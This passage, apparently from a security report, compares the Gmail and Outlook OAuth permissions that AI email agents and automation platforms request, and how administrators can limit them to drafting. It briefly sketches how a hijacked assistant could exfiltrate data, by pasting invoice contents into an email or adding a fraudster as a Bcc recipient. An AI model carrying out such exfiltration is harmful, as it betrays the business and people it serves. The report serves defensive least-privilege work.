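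| Gmail server for Codex | Drafts, sends, labels, trashes | gmail.modify, gmail.compose, gmail.send | gmail.modify alone gives the same access |
| Gemini CLI extension | Reads; seven writing tools, including send | gmail.readonly, gmail.modify | gmail.modify alone gives the same access |
| Veryfront | Reads, drafts, sends, labels, trashes | gmail.modify | No |
| Arcade, reading and drafting tools | Reads, drafts | gmail.readonly, gmail.compose | No |
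| Two-tool MCP server | Reads unread mail, drafts replies | gmail.readonly, gmail.compose | No |
| Ai Mails add-on | Drafts a reply when the user clicks | Add-on compose scope, gmail.addons.current.message.readonly | Probably, with the non-sensitive reading scope |

Fyxer, a commercial inbox assistant, is missing from the table because its help page doesn't name its scopes. Fyxer tells customers that it drafts replies but never sends them, and that it requests only the permissions its features need. Both statements can be true even if its Gmail token allows sending. Fyxer also sorts mail into categories, and if it uses Gmail labels for this, it needs gmail.modify, which also permits sending. Gmail customers therefore rely on Fyxer's software not to send mail. Outlook customers can check whether the list of permissions includes Mail.Send. If it doesn't, Microsoft also prevents Fyxer from sending.

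The email program Superhuman has an MCP server that works with Gmail and Outlook accounts. Superhuman says a company that wants to restrict sending while it tries out the server can tell its employees to use a read-only mode. This depends on each employee following the instruction, and the company would have trouble checking because Superhuman doesn't yet log an agent's actions separately from the user's.

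### What Outlook products request

OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* lists 14 permissions for the email app. They include Mail.ReadWrite, Mail.Send and MailboxSettings.ReadWrite, which would also let an app create a forwarding rule. To leave out Mail.Send, an administrator must first turn off every action that uses it, including any in ChatGPT's other Microsoft apps, and then remove the permission from the request. Microsoft's screen then offers a choice between accepting the whole request and cancelling it.

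Microsoft would block ChatGPT from sending email without the Mail.Send permission, even if someone later turned the send action back on. The administrator should check that drafts reach Outlook, because OpenAI's example prompts include drafting a reply, but its list of what the app can do doesn't mention saving drafts in the mailbox.

Two organisations can use the same product with very different access. Chico State's *Connect Microsoft 365 Apps (Outlook, Teams, SharePoint) to ChatGPT* tells people at the university that the apps are read-only and can't send email.

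Claude's Microsoft 365 connector can draft, send and forward mail and create inbox rules. The request shown to an administrator includes the permissions for all these actions, but Anthropic uses them only if the organisation enables the writing tools. Accepting the request approves every permission in it for everyone in the organisation. An administrator who wants to allow only drafting can then revoke Mail.Send in Microsoft Entra and keep Mail.ReadWrite. They should also revoke MailboxSettings.ReadWrite and Calendars.ReadWrite, because inbox rules and invitations can send information out too.

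An administrator who revokes the writing tools' permissions can easily restore them by accident. Anthropic warns that the tools stay visible in its desktop app after the change, and that calls to them fail. The resulting error may direct the administrator to the original consent link, and following it approves every permission again for every user.

Revoking Mail.Send is still safer than relying on the connector's settings. In organisations that used the connector before it had writing tools, Anthropic blocks some of those tools by default. On or after 9 December 2026, it will switch each blocked tool to "Needs approval" unless an administrator has chosen the tool's setting, the organisation has blocked the whole connector, or the organisation uses Anthropic's arrangements for health data. Claude could then offer to send mail in an organisation that had relied on the block, though Microsoft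 will refuse to send it if the organisation has never granted Mail.Send.

The connector also rejects attachments, whether Claude is sending, forwarding or drafting an email. A hijacked assistant couldn't send the firm's invoices as files through the connector, but it could copy their contents into the text of an email.

Organisations that run Claude's desktop app on another company's AI service can use a local version of the connector, which makes draft-only access simpler. It is read-only until an administrator adds further permissions to a list, and each writing tool appears only if its permission is listed. Adding Mail.ReadWrite makes the drafting tools available but not the sending ones. The administrator needs a new app registration for draft-only access, because Microsoft issues tokens with every permission the organisation has already approved for an app, even if the app requests fewer.

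### Two Outlook products that only draft

Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP* describes a server that searches a user's mail and creates drafts. The server requests Mail.ReadWrite but not Mail.Send, because Unique wants the user to send messages deliberately in Outlook. This is the clearest example in the sample of a developer using Microsoft's separation of draft and send permissions.

Even so, the server sometimes requests more access than it needs. It requests Mail.ReadWrite.Shared, which covers shared mailboxes, from every user, even if the organisation has turned off the feature that uses them. At the firm, this could let an assistant meant for the owner's mail change messages in a mailbox the owner shares with the bookkeeper. Turning on the calendar feature also gives the server permission to create events, and Outlook emails invitations to the guests.

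Unique states that these permissions require an administrator's consent only if the organisation has disabled user consent. However, under the policy Microsoft extended to mail in late 2025, many organisations require administrator consent for Mail.ReadWrite.

OpenWork's endpoint for Outlook drafts also never sends mail. The caller uses an OpenWork key, and OpenWork calls Microsoft. The Microsoft token needs Mail.ReadWrite, so it can also read, change and delete mail. The endpoint's documentation doesn't list the connection's other permissions, so a customer has to check whether they include Mail.Send.

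The endpoint also lets the caller choose any recipients, including Bcc recipients. A hijacked assistant could draft a harmless-looking reply to the supplier with the fraudster in the Bcc field, and the owner might send it without noticing. The broker designed for the firm avoids this by filling in the recipient itself.

### Outlook permissions compared

Most of the automation platforms in the sample list a broad set of permissions. Workato's Outlook connector requests Mail.Send, Mail.ReadWrite and calendar access by default so that all its triggers and actions work, though Workato also publishes a minimum set. UiPath needs only Mail.Read and User.Read.All to create a connection, but lists 17 permissions for all its activities to work. Okta tells customers to enable both Mail.ReadWrite and Mail.Send in its *Guidance for Office 365 Mail connector*. A reply to an n8n user in *Can't authorize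 teams and outlook* gives a similar list. Veryfront's *Microsoft Outlook* also includes both, plus Mail.Read, which Mail.ReadWrite already covers.

The AI company Airia lists the permissions required by each tool on its MCP server. According to Airia, creating a draft requires Mail.ReadWrite or one of its wider versions, and sending requires Mail.Send. A developer can therefore see which permissions a drafting agent needs, although the token may still include more.

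Sophiie's AI business assistant and Reevo's sales software, which connects to Outlook, both request permission to read, write and send mail. Both companies' guides also explain how an administrator can let employees approve these permissions themselves. Sophiie's guide, *Microsoft Work Account*, does this by adding them to Microsoft's "Low" list, which is for permissions that administrators consider low-risk. Adding Mail.Send to this list can also let employees approve sending for other apps.

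| Product | What it does with mail | Main mail permissions | Narrower option for a drafting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Reads, moves, sends | Mail.ReadWrite, Mail.Send, MailboxSettings.ReadWrite | Turn off actions that need Mail.Send, then leave it out |
| Claude, hosted connector | Reads, drafts, sends, creates inbox rules | Mail.ReadWrite, Mail.Send, MailboxSettings.ReadWrite | Revoke all but Mail.ReadWrite and the reading permissions |
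| Workato | Whatever the customer builds | Mail.ReadWrite, Mail.Send | Start from the minimum set |
| UiPath | Whatever the customer builds | Mail.ReadWrite, Mail.Send, MailboxSettings.ReadWrite | Start from the minimum set and add Mail.ReadWrite |
| n8n | Whatever the user builds | Mail.ReadWrite, Mail.Send | Mail.ReadWrite alone, if the product allows it |
| Okta | Whatever the customer builds | Mail.ReadWrite, Mail.Send | Mail.ReadWrite alone, if the product allows it |
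| Veryfront | Supplies mail tools for AI apps | Mail.Read, Mail.ReadWrite, Mail.Send | Mail.ReadWrite alone, if the product allows it |
| Sophiie | Connects a business assistant | Mail.ReadWrite, Mail.Send | Mail.ReadWrite alone, if the product allows it |
| Reevo | Connects sales software | Mail.Read, Mail.ReadWrite, Mail.Send | Mail.ReadWrite alone, if the product allows it |
| Airia | Reads, drafts, sends | Depends on the tool | Choose only the reading and drafting tools, then check the token |
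| OpenWork, draft endpoint | Creates drafts | Mail.ReadWrite; others not listed | Check the connection for Mail.Send |
| Claude, local connector | Reads; other tools optional | Read-only by default | Add only Mail.ReadWrite |
| Unique | Reads, drafts | Mail.ReadWrite, Mail.ReadWrite.Shared | Drop the shared permission if the product allows it |

Nine products list Mail.Send among the permissions for their full features. Four of them (ChatGPT, Claude's hosted connector, Workato and UiPath) document a smaller set of permissions or a way to remove Mail.Send. Claude's local connector and Unique's server can create drafts without it, but it is unclear whether Airia and OpenWork can. The Gmail sample has no equivalent, because a Gmail token that can create drafts can also send them, even if the customer removes the gmail.send scope.

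### One credential for every tool

A platform that offers dozens of mail operations often uses a single credential for all of them. Users can then add a step to a workflow without signing in again, but a workflow that uses only one operation still gets the permissions for all of them.

The n8n user who found the extra scopes needed only gmail.send and two calendar scopes, and was trying to get an app through Google's verification. The user hadn't entered the extra Gmail scopes in Google's console, so they suspected n8n's credential. Another person asked for a solution, but nobody posted one before the thread closed.

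n8n's documentation supports the diagnosis. n8n's *Google OAuth2 single service* gives the steps for setting up the standard credential, and none of them lets the user choose scopes. A more general Google credential does accept a list, but n8n's *Google OAuth2 generic* names only six Gmail scopes that work with it. Neither gmail.readonly nor gmail.send is among them. Someone building the firm's assistant with this credential would need gmail.modify, because gmail.compose doesn't cover received mail.

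A reply in *How to set Gmail OAuth for ONLY READ?* suggests working around this by setting up n8n's generic OAuth credential and entering the scope by hand. The original poster objected that they would then have to build a web request for each operation that n8n's Gmail integration already provides. That is a burden for a workflow with many steps, but it may be worthwhile for the firm's assistant, which needs only a few calls to find an email, read it and save a draft.

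Make, another automation platform, shares credentials between Google services, so those a developer enters for Gmail are also ready for Google Drive, according to Make's *Connection and scope reference*. The Nylas customer who had to add Mail.ReadWrite just to send mail had a related problem, because Nylas's design required more access than Microsoft's API did.

Cumulative permission levels have a similar effect. In workspace-mcp, a developer who wants drafts also gets permission to label mail and move it to the trash. Microsoft has used the same approach for Outlook add-ins, small programs that run inside Outlook. Microsoft's *Understanding Outlook add-in permissions* describes four levels, each including everything in the level below, so an add-in that needs one feature from the top level gets all the other features too.

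### Copied permission lists

Setup guides often give a complete list of permissions that a developer can paste in. Cequence's guide lists its five Gmail scopes, including mail.google.com, in the table of values to enter. A developer in a hurry is likely to copy that table, although the guide elsewhere advises starting with the minimum read-only set and recommends gmail.readonly and gmail.send for most automation.

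The recommended pair of permissions doesn't suit the firm's assistant either. It allows reading and sending but not saving drafts, so an assistant built on that advice would have less access to the mailbox but couldn't leave a reply for the owner to check.

Forum answers can spread mistakes in the same way. In *Minimal Microsoft Entra Scopes Required*, a reply lists Mail.ReadWrite among the minimum permissions for n8n and says the Outlook step couldn't send email without it. The list omits Mail.Send, which Microsoft requires for sending. An agent with only the listed permissions could draft email but not send it. That suits the firm's assistant, but a developer who expected to send email would see an error and might add every permission n8n supports.

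### Avoiding a second consent request

Requesting a permission later can interrupt a working product. Okta's *Scopes for Gmail connector cards* lists the scopes for each action and tells customers to reauthorise an existing connection to pick up any changes. SecureAuth's *Microsoft 365 Graph*, the documentation for a gateway that controls agents' access, reports that when the company added Microsoft To Do, calls to it failed with a 403 error until each user reconnected.

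With SecureAuth, an administrator can make an agent read-only by setting a policy that blocks writing, and nobody has to sign in again. But the token keeps its write permissions, so a policy error would leave them available to the agent.

The recruiting software company SeekOut does request extra mail access later. A banner invites users to upgrade, and someone at the customer's organisation then contacts support, confirms that the decision applies to everyone and, if necessary, has an administrator approve the new scope. Customers can refuse the wider access and keep what they have. However, several people must act before the new feature works, so a developer might understandably prefer to request everything on the first day.

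None of these companies says it chose broad permissions to avoid asking users for permission a second time, but that is a plausible reason, especially for a start-up that loses customers at every extra sign-in.

### Permissions for planned features

Google bans apps from requesting access for future features, which should prevent some broad requests. For instance, an app that only reads mail shouldn't request gmail.modify just because its developer hopes to add labels next year. Google also tells developers to request access when the user needs the feature that requires it.

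For sending, the ban has little effect on an app that already writes drafts, because gmail.compose covers any sending tool its developer adds later.

OpenAI lets administrators approve Microsoft permissions before the actions that use them are available, and its review page marks those actions as "Upcoming". Google's rule doesn't apply to Microsoft permissions. Approving early spares a large organisation a series of approvals, and the label at least makes administrators aware of what they are approving.

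An administrator who wants ChatGPT only to draft mail should leave optional permissions for upcoming actions out of the request. ChatGPT also has a setting that enables all new actions, only those that read, or none. If the administrator approves Mail.Send early and enables all new actions, ChatGPT could start sending mail without any further decision by the organisation.

### Studies of excess permissions and consent

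Academic researchers studying agents' permissions have also found excess access, but their samples weren't designed to measure how common it is among email agents. Zhu and colleagues found it in ChatGPT's Gmail connector, which listed only actions for reading at the time. OpenAI has since added drafting and sending, so some of the excess access may have been for planned features, though the study doesn't establish OpenAI's reasons.

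The larger study, *SkillScope*, measured what agents' skills do rather than which mail scopes they request, so its rate of excess actions doesn't show how many email agents have more permissions than they need. *OAuthHub* is more relevant because it covers OAuth scopes, but its Slack example involves Google Drive, not email.

There is even less evidence on whether people read mail permissions or refuse them. Zhu and colleagues simulated users with different levels of caution, so their approval figures don't show how real people behave. A study of real users would have to record what they saw on the consent screen, what they thought it allowed and whether they had a practical way to refuse.

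Users often can't let an email agent save drafts without also letting it send. On Microsoft's consent screen for ChatGPT, an administrator can only accept the whole request or cancel it. Google lets users refuse individual scopes, but a reply to an n8n user who wanted read-only access warned that declining the scopes n8n requests leads to a 403 error. ChatGPT and Veryfront each request a single Gmail scope, gmail.modify, which covers both saving drafts and sending, so users can't refuse sending separately on the consent screen.
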